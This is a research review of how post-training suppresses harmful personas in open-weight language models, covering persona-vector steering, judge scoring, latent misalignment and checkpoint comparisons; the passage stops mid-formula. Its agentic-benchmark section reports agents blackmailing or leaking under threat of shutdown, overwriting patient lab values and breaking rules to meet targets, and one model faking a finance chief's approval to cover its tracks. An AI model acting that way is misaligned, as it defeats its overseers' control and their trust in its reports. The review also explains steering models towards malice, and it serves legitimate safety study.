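# How instruction tuning and safety training suppress harmful personas in open-weight language models, and how much harmful behaviour remains latent

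## Instruction tuning, safety training and harmful personas: the basic ideas

An open-weight language model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Many are chat models, which answer questions as a polite and helpful assistant. These models almost never reply to ordinary questions with malice, but a suitable prompt, a change to the numbers inside the network while it runs, or a modest amount of further training can make them recommend theft or cruelty. Researchers want to know which parts of training produce the good behaviour and what happens to the bad behaviour that training displaces. The second question matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones, because developers cannot supervise copies that others have downloaded.

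### From text predictor to assistant

Developers first train a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over a very large collection of text. The result is a pretrained model, which papers often call a "base model", though some use that name for a chat model they are about to alter. A pretrained model continues the text it is given, so it may not answer a question. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a model that responds to a question about the capital of France with more questions about Germany and Italy, as if continuing a quiz. Lambert also compares how two models continue an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. The pretrained Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then continues with fragments about treaties and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model, gives the name and the dates in office and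 then stops.

To continue a story or a forum thread well, a model has to keep track of who is speaking and what they want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) includes a passage written by the pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which Linda hopes that her former colleague David will recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job himself and writes a lukewarm reference. Writing David's part does not make the model disloyal. Marks and colleagues compare a pretrained model to an author who can voice any character, and call these characters personas. The word has no settled definition, but in practice researchers measure a persona by how strongly a model's answers express given traits.

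*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) already described a chatbot as closer to an improviser than to an actor with a script. The model starts with a range of possible characters and narrows it as the dialogue goes on. A prompt alone can narrow it somewhat. Marks and colleagues recall a 2021 experiment in which fourteen sample conversations, placed before the user's question, were enough to make a pretrained model act as a rough assistant.

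Post-training makes that character the default, so that no sample conversations are necessary. It usually combines several methods:

- Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), keeps the prediction objective of pretraining but applies it to example requests paired with good answers.
- Preference training teaches a model which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns those judgements and then scores the chat model's attempts, while direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from the pairs themselves.
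- Reinforcement learning on checkable answers sets the model problems, in mathematics for instance, and rewards solutions that a program can confirm.

SFT only shows the model answers to imitate, whereas preference training also shows it answers to avoid, a difference that matters for harmful behaviour.

Safety training uses these methods to teach a model to refuse or redirect harmful requests and to avoid harmful conduct. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model. To leave out safety training, its developers filtered safety-related requests and refusals out of the training examples, then rewarded the model for answering every query.

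Marks and colleagues think that post-training leaves the author in place and refines one character, the Assistant. Part of their evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's internal activity into recognisable features. Autoencoders trained on a pretrained model usually still work on the chat model built from it. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and leave open whether something other than the Assistant character also drives behaviour. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how far a model is from its Assistant persona and concluded that post-training "only loosely tethers" the model to it. Lambert is sympathetic to the idea that post-training mostly draws out what pretraining put in, but expects it to hold only for lighter post-training, since developers now use far more computing power on reinforcement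 learning than before. If that is right, findings from a lightly post-trained model of seven billion parameters may not carry over to a large reasoning model.

### Harmful character and harmful compliance

Suppose a user has found a neighbour's lost wallet, full of cash, and asks what to do. A malicious answer would be to keep the money and return the empty wallet, since the neighbour should have been more careful. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) uses this exchange to illustrate an "evil" persona, and the same question appears in other trait tests. The term "harmful character" refers to cases like this one, where the user asked for nothing harmful and all the malice came from the character that answered.

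A model shows harmful compliance when it gives harmful help that a user asked for, even in a friendly tone. An example is naming a supplier when a user asks where to buy steroids. Lambert reports that researchers put this question to versions of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to be sarcastic, caring, casual, protective or poetic. Every version declined, each in its own manner.

The helpful-only GPT-4o shows the opposite pattern. It had learnt to comply with every request, yet it scored only 7% on a test of misalignment (the tendency to act against human interests or the developer's intentions). Its failures were confined to a few narrow areas, and its other answers showed no general malice. This is only one closed model, and its failures were grave. They included suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, and could count as bad character as easily as blind helpfulness. Still, a model can evidently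 stop refusing requests without becoming broadly malicious.

Many measurements fail to distinguish greater compliance with harmful requests from a change in the model's character. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a benchmark called EMERGE partly to separate them. It focuses on emergent misalignment, the broad malicious behaviour that can follow fine-tuning a model on a narrow flawed task such as writing insecure code. EMERGE scores eight behaviours separately and also records refusals. Even so, its test for dangerous content includes requests for malware, so a higher score on that test mainly means that the model complies more often, while a higher score for anti-human sentiment is closer to a change of character.

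### Persona vectors and steering

These models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers. For each token, the network keeps a long list of numbers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result to it. This running list is called the residual stream, and its numbers are called activations. Each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the difference between two lists gives a direction in that space.

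Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, on the idea that a character trait corresponds to such a direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues reuse the method, as do Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*. The researchers first obtain two sets of answers from a model, one under instructions to show the trait and one under instructions to show its opposite. For each answer they average the residual stream at one chosen layer over the tokens of the answer. The persona vector is the mean over the trait-expressing answers minus the mean over the opposite ones:

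$$v = \frac{1}{|S^+|}\sum_{i \in S^+} a_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|S^-|}\sum_{j \in S^-} a_j$$

Here $S^+$ and $S^-$ are the two sets of answers and $a_i$ is the averaged activation for answer $i$. Steering then adds a multiple of the vector to the residual stream $h$ at that layer while the model writes:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it.

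In a toy network with only two activations, suppose two malicious answers have average activations (5, 6) and (7, 8), and two kind ones have (2, 4) and (4, 2). The means are (6, 7) and (3, 3), so $v$ = (3, 4), which has length 5. Steering an ordinary answer at (4, 3) moves it to (5.5, 5) with $\alpha$ = 0.5 and to (2.5, 1) with $\alpha$ = −0.5. Researchers can also use the vector without steering, by projecting an activation onto it to measure how far the activation lies along the trait direction. The ordinary answer projects to (4×3 + 3×4)/5 = 4.8, close to the kind average of 4.2 and well below the malicious average of 9.2. The positive steering raises its projection to 7.3.

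The same $\alpha$ can be a shove in one model and a nudge in another, because the typical size of activations differs between models and changes a great deal during pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore rescale:

$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

where $\mu$ is the average length of the activations in the model they steer and $c$ is the size of the push as a fraction of it. In the toy network, if activations have an average length of 5, $c$ = 0.5 adds (1.5, 2), just as $\alpha$ = 0.5 did. If they have an average length of 50, $c$ = 0.5 adds (15, 20), and the old $\alpha$ = 0.5 would hardly register.

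Lambert writes that as the push towards "evil" grows, the advice goes from slightly less ethical to manipulative, and then to extreme content delivered with apparent enthusiasm. A strong push also tends to make the text less coherent, and some work suggests that the trait itself eventually weakens again.

A model can have more than one evil direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted three evil vectors from the pretrained OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published training checkpoints, using character descriptions for one, dialogues for another and stories for the third. All three raised the evil score, but the cosine similarity between any two was below 0.5 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions). Failing to extract a vector is only weak evidence that a model lacks the trait, because the method can fail for other reasons. When Zeng and colleagues tried it on gpt-oss-20b,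 an open-weight OpenAI model, the model refused to write the malicious examples, so there was nothing to average.

### How a judge model assigns scores

Tens of thousands of answers are too many to grade by hand, so a second language model grades them. Moskvoretskii and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini the prompt, the continuation and a definition of the trait, and asked for a number from 0 (trait absent) to 100 (strongly present), or the word REFUSAL if the model had declined. They used a separate question to score coherence, so that garbled text would not be mistaken for malice. When they extracted vectors, they kept only answers that scored above 50 on both scales.

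Domingues and colleagues read the judge more finely. A language model produces a probability for every possible next token, and they average over all the valid scores instead of taking the one number that the judge happens to print:

$$s = \frac{\sum_t t\,p(t)}{\sum_t p(t)}$$

with $t$ running over the numeric scores. Say the judge puts probability 0.5 on 20, 0.3 on 40 and 0.1 on refusal. The score is (10 + 12)/0.8 = 27.5. EMERGE's scale runs the other way from a trait score, with 100 for full alignment, and an answer below 30 counts as misaligned, so this one does. A single draw from the judge could have printed 40 and let it through. The answer would count as a refusal only if the refusal token outweighed all the numbers together.

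These numbers depend on how reliably the judge models grade answers. Human raters agreed with the judge of Moskvoretskii and colleagues 91% of the time, but only on pairs in which the judge had scored one answer below 20 and the other above 70. This agreement supports the large differences in score but gives little evidence about small ones. Zeng and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b as their judge while also testing it, so some of the answers it graded were its own. They checked it against GPT-4.1-mini on a third model for three traits and found similar curves. Domingues and colleagues use two judges from different model families and average the changes each finds, because earlier work had found that misalignment rates changed substantially when a different judge graded the same answers.

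Mean scores can also hide rare malicious answers. In one of these tests, the unsteered OLMo-3-7B had a mean evil score of 1.6, with a standard deviation of 7.6. Because scores can't go below zero, a spread that large means most answers scored near zero and a few scored high. In such cases, the share of answers above a threshold is often more informative than the mean.

### Removed, suppressed or created

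There are three possible explanations when a well-behaved model turns malicious after an experiment. The first is that training had removed the malicious behaviour and the experiment taught it again. The second is that training had only suppressed the behaviour and the experiment undid the suppression. The third is that the model never had the behaviour and the experiment created it. The first and third are hard to tell apart without the model's earlier history. Only in the second was the behaviour latent, meaning it was absent in ordinary use but could return after an intervention too small to have taught it.

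A low rate of harmful answers to ordinary questions does not prove that training has removed a harmful persona. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) finds that common remedies for emergent misalignment, such as further training on benign data, can leave a model that is misaligned only when the prompt contains certain cues. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sets a stricter standard, under which a capability is gone if restoring it takes about as much effort and computation as creating it in a model that never had it. Researchers disagree about whether any current "unlearning" method meets this standard.

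The standard suits personas less well than capabilities. Pretraining text contains many villains, so it is hard to find a comparison model that never learnt malice. People also mostly want to remove a model's readiness to answer users in a villain's voice, not its ability to write a villain.

Good evidence that training suppressed a harmful behaviour rather than removing it is that a small intervention brings it back, ideally one that does not itself teach the behaviour. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on insecure code until 29.5% of its answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, then cut the rate to 3.83% with supervised fine-tuning on general safety examples. Renewed training on insecure code raised it to 7.21% after 2,000 examples and 14.82% after 18,000. The suppression was clearly fragile.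 But the retraining used the same data that had caused the misalignment, so the model may have partly learned the behaviour again. A useful comparison would be how much the same examples change a copy of the model that never went through the first round of insecure-code training.

He and colleagues also retrained the model on reasoning problems unrelated to insecure code, and its misalignment hardly changed. But they had taught another copy of gpt-oss-20b to follow planted hints to wrong answers, and after SFT had reduced this cheating to 5.9%, training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples raised it to 11.1%. Those examples did not teach cheating, so this is the better example of a latent behaviour returning. The habit also predated the training, since the released model already followed such hints 26.1% of the time.

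In steering experiments, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that persona vectors taken from checkpoints early in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B still steer the finished chat model. Post-training had evidently not removed whatever turns such a vector into malicious text. Because a hard enough push in any direction could make a model misbehave, they also ran controls on pretraining checkpoints, pushing equally hard along random directions and along vectors computed after shuffling the labels of the two sets of answers. Both controls had effects near zero, and the real vectors had three to ten times as much effect. Zeng and colleagues ran no such controls and warn that successful steering does not identify a unique direction for a trait. Even with good controls, steering shows that a model can still produce the persona when pushed, but does not measure how readily it would do so without a push.

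The case that fine-tuning created a behaviour, rather than exposing a latent one, is strongest when the behaviour takes a lot of training to produce, stays on the topic of the training examples and repeats their content. In EMERGE, Domingues and colleagues guard against mistaking this for a broader change by scoring the original chat model and the fine-tuned model on the same questions, and by dropping questions from the domain of the fine-tuning data. For twelve of their thirteen datasets, they also train a control model on the same prompts with harmless answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so the harmful answers in the data caused the change. It is still unclear whether those answers activated an existing persona or created a new one. The best clues are how little training was enough and how far the behaviour spread beyond the examples.

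## How often unmodified models show harmful traits

Open-weight chat models rarely give malicious answers to ordinary questions. They are more likely to flatter a user, or to abandon a correct answer when the user objects. When they work as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools, many of them break rules in a quarter or more of the tests where following a rule conflicts with reaching the goal. All of this happens without steering, further training, or a prompt that asks for misconduct.

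### A map of 53 traits

Zeng and colleagues surveyed 53 traits in two chat models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Seventeen traits concern how clinicians talk to patients, eight describe teachers of young children and nine describe agents. The other nineteen are generic and include evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), hallucination (making up facts) and the Big Five personality traits. For each trait, the researchers prepared 40 questions that might draw it out.

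They classify a trait by its baseline $B$, the mean trait score of unsteered answers, and its gain $\Delta$, the average rise in that score under the strongest steering.

- Natural traits have $B \ge 70$ and $\Delta \le 10$. The model already shows them, and steering adds little.
- Steerable traits have $B < 70$ and $\Delta \ge 10$, with scores that tend to rise as the steering gets stronger.
- Intractable traits have $B < 70$ and $\Delta \le 10$, or yield no usable persona vector at all.

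| Domain | Traits | Qwen3-8B: natural / steerable / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: natural / steerable / intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 17 | 6 / 10 / 1 | 6 / 10 / 1 |
| Generic | 19 | 3 / 16 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 5 |
| Elementary teaching | 8 | 6 / 2 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 0 |
| Agentic | 9 | 9 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 0 |
| All | 53 | 24 / 28 / 1 | 29 / 18 / 6 |

Evil is one of the five intractable generic traits in gpt-oss-20b, because the model refused to write the malicious examples, though a vector taken from a fine-tuned copy later raised its evil score.

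The "steerable" class includes traits with baseline scores as different as 1 and 65, so the label doesn't show that a trait is nearly absent. For evil, sycophancy and hallucination, Zeng and colleagues publish the gains from steering rather than the unsteered scores, and the gains give only a loose upper limit on those scores. Steering raised hallucination in Qwen3-8B by 38.6 points on average. Because the scale stops at 100, the unsteered score was at most about 61. By the same calculation, the unsteered score for sycophancy in gpt-oss-20b was 67 or below. The true values may be far lower, but the map doesn't show that either is close to zero.

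The classes are also coarse. Moving the baseline cut-off by five points changed no labels, but moving the gain cut-off by the same amount changed up to ten per model. The researchers counted optimism in gpt-oss-20b as steerable, although its baseline of 76.0 and gain of 10.3 fit none of the definitions. A shortcut using only the unsteered answers and whether the model refused to write examples reproduced most labels, 49 of 53 for Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 for gpt-oss-20b.

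A board-certified psychologist who had not seen the results marked seven of the 17 clinician traits as desirable and ten as undesirable. Both models had the same six natural traits, including empathy, trustworthiness and epistemic humility, and the psychologist had marked all six as desirable. The only mismatch among the 17 was the seventh desirable trait, an exploratory stance, which neither model showed strongly by default. The psychologist considered it desirable only in moderation.

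Six traits drawn at random from the 17 would all be desirable only about once in 1,770 draws, so the match is unlikely to be chance. But it is less impressive than it sounds, because labels such as "boundary-violating" already imply that a trait is undesirable, and only one psychologist sorted the traits. The match also covers only which traits are defaults, not how often the undesirable ones appear.

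All nine agentic traits were natural in both models, including "ethical". One question for that trait is what to do when a fellow agent suggests leaving a known side effect out of a customer FAQ. A high score means that the model can describe proper conduct, but it may not behave that way when it has the tools to do otherwise.

### Malice and milder faults

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct figure for general misalignment. The researchers asked OLMo 3 7B-SFT each of 44 questions ten times. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 9 and rated more than 95% of them aligned. Scores below 3, which counted as misaligned, were very rare until the researchers trained the model on bad advice.

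Paulo and colleagues call this starting model "base", but it is a checkpoint that has already been through instruction tuning and not yet through preference training. Preference training therefore cannot explain the good result.

A figure of "more than 95%" allows for up to 21 doubtful answers out of 440, and even those may not be malicious. Some of the questions describe emergencies, such as a pan of burning oil or a child who may have swallowed a button battery, and a model can give dangerous advice through lack of knowledge. Lu and colleagues' study of the Assistant persona measured baseline rates of harmful answers between 0.5% and 4.5%, depending on the model.

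Sycophancy is more common, although its rate depends heavily on the test. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) tested five open-weight models for medical sycophancy and found that 2.53% of answers were sycophantic in single-turn conversations and 6.99% in multi-turn ones. The multi-turn rate differed widely between models. It was 0.41% for gpt-oss-120b and 14.12% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B.

*FIGS* (2026) tested eight chat models, most of them closed, on 390 multi-turn scenarios. The models failed between 26.2% and 64.4% of the scenarios, and five of the eight failed about half or more. The tests differ too much for close comparison of their scores, but the rate of unprovoked malice is clearly nearer zero than the rate of sycophancy.

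### When models act as agents

Agentic tests give a model files, commands or an inbox and record what it does with them. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed ten models in 35 simulated office jobs. Only one of the models, DeepSeek-R1, was open-weight. During routine tasks, the agent comes across a threat to itself, such as a scheduled shutdown or the loss of a tool, and an opportunity to misbehave for its own benefit. The researchers then removed the threat, the opportunity or both. Nobody asks the agent for anything harmful, so its misconduct is close to what a harmful character would do.

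*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports how often an unmodified Llama 3.3 70B Instruct used blackmail or leaked information in two similar scenarios, where the agent also has a goal it could protect by misbehaving.

Other tests apply ordinary workplace pressure. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested twelve models, seven of them open-weight, on 40 scenarios in which an agent can meet a performance target only by breaking a rule (*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*). In one scenario, an agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial. The database holds 55 patients, but 25 of them have a laboratory value of 10.5, above the limit of 10.0. MiniMax-M2.7 treated these 25 values as probable data entry errors, without any evidence in the records, and overwrote them.

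*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang et al., 2026) tested twelve open models in 97 workplace scenarios. A well-meaning user assigns the agent a job and leaves, but the agent cannot finish it without breaking a rule, for instance by paying an invoice that lacks a second signature. The user states the rule in one version, while in another it appears only in an internal document that the agent has to read.

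| Test | Situation | Open-weight models | Runs with misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Neither threat nor opportunity | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.1% |
| | Threat only | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.7% |
| | Opportunity only | DeepSeek-R1 | 18.4% |
| | Threat and opportunity | DeepSeek-R1 | 33.1% |
| *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* | Blackmail scenario | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.6% |
| | Leaking scenario | Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6% |
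| Li and colleagues | Target stated as an incentive | Seven | 15.8% to 42.5% |
| | Target stated as an order | Seven | 16.7% to 45.0% |
| Lee and colleagues | Rule stated by the user | Twelve | 4.7% on average |
| | Rule in an internal document | Twelve | 32.2% on average |

Agents rarely misbehave when nothing in the situation favours misconduct, and some serious acts, such as blackmail, are also rare. Misconduct is more common when a goal conflicts with a rule. Because the researchers built this conflict into every scenario, the percentages are not estimates of how often agents misbehave at work, and Li and colleagues warn against reading their results that way. The choice of scenario can also change the rate greatly. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) tested agents with conflicts over loyalty and self-preservation and found rates from 22% to 98% across models.

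A model's rank on one test is a poor guide to its rank on another. The 12 models that Lee and colleagues tested broke the documented rule in 32.2% of runs on average, but they fell into two separate groups. The two gpt-oss models, three Gemma 4 models and Muse Glimmer 30B broke it in 50% to 66% of runs. The other six, all Qwen, DeepSeek or GLM models, broke it in 0.5% to 6.2%. Yet an earlier Qwen model, Qwen3.6-27B, had the highest rate of the seven open-weight models that Li and colleagues tested.

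Low rates can also reflect weak performance. Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest rate of those seven but the highest average severity score, probably because it was often negligent without engaging in deliberate misconduct. Lee and colleagues note that gpt-oss-20b often used no work tool, so some of its clean runs were failures to do the job.

In most of these cases, the misconduct is probably not a sign of a harmful character. Lee and colleagues also ran every task with instructions to keep going until the work was done, which raised the average violation rate for documented rules to 43.6%. In a sample of the violations that occurred only under those instructions, the agent's most common reason for overriding the rule was the user's goal (83%). The user had asked for legitimate work, so this was not harmful compliance in the usual sense either. It looks more like excessive eagerness to finish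 a task.

The agents usually knew about the rule they broke. In 89% of the sampled violations of documented rules, the agent had written the rule down before acting. When Li and colleagues asked gpt-oss-120b to judge its own 29 misaligned runs, it rated 26 of them unethical. Some agents also covered up what they had done. Muse Glimmer 30B recorded an approval that a finance chief had never given, then submitted the regulatory return.

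### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a model gives 200 answers and none is malicious. The true rate could still be above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate $p$ at which a clean run of $n$ independent answers would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For $n$ = 200 this gives 1.49%.

The answers are rarely independent, however. Moskvoretskii and colleagues, for example, score 200 answers that come from 20 prompts with ten samples each. Ten harmless answers about a lost wallet say little about how the model would reply to a question about revenge. If answers to the same question have a correlation of $\rho$, and there are $m$ answers per question, the effective sample size is roughly

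$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With $m$ = 10 and $\rho$ = 0.5, the 200 answers are equivalent to about 36 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to 7.9%. In the extreme case, where all answers to the same question have the same outcome, the effective sample size is 20, the number of questions, and the bound is 13.9%. Both bounds assume that new questions resemble the ones tested.

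Li and colleagues apply the cautious version to Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model that had no misaligned runs in 80. The runs came from 40 scenarios in two versions each, so they count scenarios instead of runs and get an upper bound of 8.81% (using a slightly stricter two-sided interval). Treating the runs as independent would have roughly halved that bound. The caution is necessary because misalignment can depend heavily on the scenario. In two scenarios with almost the same statistical task, the misalignment rate across the models was 66.7% when the work was for a journal submission and 4.5% when it was for a grant renewal.

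A test that finds no malicious answers does not show that a popular open-weight model is almost never malicious in use. If 1 in 100,000 answers were malicious, a million conversations with one answer each would contain about ten malicious answers. A test of 200 answers would miss the behaviour 99.8% of the time, and a tester would need about 300,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The 1.49% upper bound from a clean test of 200 answers is compatible with nearly 15,000 malicious answers in the same million conversations.

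### Mistakes by the judge

When the true rate is low, even a good judge can produce most of the apparent misconduct. Let $p$ be the true share of malicious answers, $s$ the share of those that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. The measured rate is

$$q = sp + f(1-p)$$

If $p$ = 0.1%, $s$ = 95% and $f$ = 1%, the judge flags 1.1% of answers. This is eleven times the true rate, and more than 90% of the flagged answers are harmless.

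DeepSeek-R1 also had the same measured rate, 1.1%, in the runs where Zhang and colleagues removed both threat and opportunity. Some of those cases may be false alarms, because they found that their judge often read neutral phrases as malicious. When they compared the judge with a human expert on 105 responses, Cohen's kappa was 0.79 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). That is good enough to trust a rate of 33%, but it is little help in assessing a rate of 1%, since a 1% false-alarm rate would produce only about one error in 105 responses. A person could catch the false alarms by reading every flagged answer, which is quick when there are few of them, but finding the malicious answers that the judge missed is much harder.

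Several studies use more than one judge. Li and colleagues used four, and in 96.5% of cases at least three of them agreed on whether a run was misaligned, although no human checked the scores. In *PERSONA* (2026), trait scores from three judges built by different organisations showed the same trends as steering increased. Such agreement shows that a result doesn't depend on a single judge, but all the judges may make the same mistake.

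The choice of judge can also affect high scores more than low ones. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1-mini with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average evil score of the unsteered pretrained model rose only from 1.6 to 1.8, while the average for one set of steered dialogues rose from about 20 to 48. Part of the larger increase may come from the steering vector rather than the scoring, because each judge also selected the examples used to compute the vector.

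Lee and colleagues avoid the problem for their main result, the violation rates, by using a program instead of a judge to check whether the protected payment, file or message changed. This method only works for misconduct that leaves such a trace, so it cannot score cruel advice.

### The pretrained model scores low too

The unsteered score of 1.6 out of 100 is for OLMo-3-7B at its final pretraining checkpoint, before any instruction tuning or safety training. It averages the scores for three kinds of prompt: character descriptions (1.5), dialogues (1.3) and stories (1.9). Since scores can't be negative, at most 3.2% of the answers could have scored 50 or higher.

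The prompts help explain this result. They are neutral openings, which the model continues for up to 64 tokens. In one, a man called Alex has to advise someone on getting ahead at work. Most text that begins this way does not go on to introduce a malicious character, so a pretrained model can be capable of writing one and still rarely do so here.

A chat model's low score on neutral questions therefore doesn't show that safety training worked, because the model may have started with a low score. The result for OLMo 3 7B-SFT supports this, since more than 95% of its answers were aligned before any preference training. Neither figure shows that safety training does nothing. Its effect should be easier to see on harmful requests, which the neutral questions leave out, or on prompts that often lead a pretrained model to give malicious answers.

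The two OLMo results can't be compared directly either, because one judge scored how evil a short passage about Alex was and the other scored how well an answer to a user matched human values. A fair comparison would use the same questions on successive checkpoints of the same model.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared sycophancy across 13 checkpoints from five model lineages. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the pretrained models but present in every post-trained checkpoint. Post-training therefore seems to have added this milder fault rather than suppressed it.

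## Comparing checkpoints: which training stage lowers harmful traits

Most developers publish a finished chat model and sometimes the pretrained model it was built from. If the two behave differently, outsiders can't tell which stage of post-training caused the difference. A few open projects also publish a checkpoint from each stage, so researchers can run the same test on every checkpoint and see after which stage the result changes.

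*Represented but misread* (2026) follows three such families. OLMo 2 7B went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable answers. OLMo 3 7B splits after pretraining into a reasoning line called Think, a conversational line called Instruct, and a third line that applies reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model. Apertus 1.5 8B went through SFT, then reinforcement learning, then DPO, then a final alignment stage.

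A before-and-after test measures a training stage's effect on the model it started from, which may differ from its effect without the earlier stages. In all three families, DPO started from a model that SFT had already taught to answer as an assistant. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on that family, SFT for the Instruct line started from the Think line's SFT checkpoint. The label "after SFT" can therefore mislead, because for the Instruct line it means after two rounds of SFT.

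### Persona vectors through OLMo 3's training

Moskvoretskii and colleagues used these checkpoints to trace four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. They sampled 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens, with most of them early in the run. At each one they tried to extract a persona vector for each trait, and measured its effect as

$$\Delta = \text{trait score with steering} - \text{trait score without steering}$$

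One experiment steered each checkpoint with its own vector. Another used vectors from pretraining checkpoints to steer the final pretrained model and the Instruct checkpoints after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

Usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens. Before that, the model could not write coherent text that expressed the traits, so the method had nothing to average. The underlying representation may therefore have formed earlier. The traits developed at different speeds. The evil vector's effect levelled off almost as soon as the researchers could extract the vector, whereas the humour vector had only a weak effect even at the end of pretraining.

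The early evil persona was crude. At the 21-billion-token checkpoint, the researchers asked the model to continue a sentence about how a man called Alex would deal with business competitors. Without steering, the model wrote that he would produce things nobody else could. With steering, it wrote that the only way to get rid of the competitors was to kill them, and the judge gave this an evil score of 89.5.

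The vectors kept changing after that. The earliest ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a similarity close to zero, so 0.3 is a real resemblance, but it is well below the 1 that identical directions would have. Part of the change was in content. Among the evil answers used to extract the vectors, sadism (harm for pleasure) became more common early in pretraining, while harm as a means to an end was common throughout.

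Even so, the early vectors could still steer the finished chat model, though later ones generally had a larger effect.

The three post-training stages had different effects:

- After SFT, steering towards impoliteness had less effect than before. Steering towards evil, sycophancy and humour had more.
- After DPO, the effects for evil and sycophancy fell. Most of the suppression of these two traits happened here.
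- Reinforcement learning on checkable answers reduced the effects only slightly further.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues present this comparison in graphs, without a table of exact values, so the order of the stages is clearer than the size of each step. They suggest that SFT lowered impoliteness because its example answers are polite. They attribute the apparent rise in evil to the trait being easier to extract from instruction-tuned models. That could explain the result of the experiment that used each checkpoint's own vector, but not the result of the one in which every vector came from pretraining.

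Another possible cause is a change in the test. The pretrained model continued passages about Alex, while the chat models answered users in their normal chat format. The researchers also chose a new push size for the chat models (for evil, 0.55 of the typical activation length instead of 0.5). The step from pretraining to SFT is therefore the least reliable part of the comparison. The drop from SFT to DPO is better evidence because both checkpoints are chat models.

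### What a smaller steering effect means

$\Delta$ measures how much steering changes a model's trait score, not how often the model misbehaves without steering. Suppose two checkpoints both have an unsteered evil score of 1, and the same steering raises it to 41 at the first and 16 at the second. Steering affects the second checkpoint less, but a user who asks an ordinary question will see no difference between them. The pretrained model's unsteered evil score was only 1.6, so there was very little unprompted malice for later training to remove.

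$\Delta$ can also fall because unsteered behaviour gets worse. If a model's sycophancy score is 5 without steering and 45 with it, $\Delta$ is 40. If a later stage raises only the unsteered score, to 25, $\Delta$ drops to 20 even though the model now flatters users more. This matters especially for sycophancy, because Yao and colleagues found that post-training adds a tendency to abandon correct answers. DPO may have made OLMo 3 harder to steer towards flattery without making it flatter users any less.

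### The replication on Apertus-8B

Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the study on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data and a different tokenizer. Its earliest public checkpoint comes after 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of pretraining, so this replication can't confirm the figure of 0.22%. Vectors for the traits already existed at that checkpoint, and vectors from later checkpoints were more effective on the chat model.

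The chat model was generally easier to steer than OLMo 3, and post-training seemed to have suppressed its traits less. Evil was the exception. Evil vectors from the first 13 trillion of the 15 trillion pretraining tokens had almost no effect on the chat model, while early vectors for impoliteness and sycophancy mostly still worked. The researchers steered less strongly toward evil (0.3) than toward sycophancy (0.5) or impoliteness (0.7), which may account for some of the difference between traits but not for the difference between early and late evil vectors.

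The claim that early vectors survive post-training holds less well in the second model for evil, the most important trait here. The replication also covered only the finished chat model, not the earlier training stages, so the finding that DPO does most of the suppression rests on one model family.

### How DPO changes a model

DPO may suppress a trait that SFT leaves alone because it also trains on answers to avoid, and lowers each of them relative to a better one. *Olmo 3* used a version of the loss that adjusts for the length of the answers. It starts from the average change per token in an answer's log-probability:

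$$r(y) = \frac{\log p(y|x) - \log p_0(y|x)}{|y|}$$

The loss for one pair of answers is then

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,r(y_c) - \beta\,r(y_r)\big)$$

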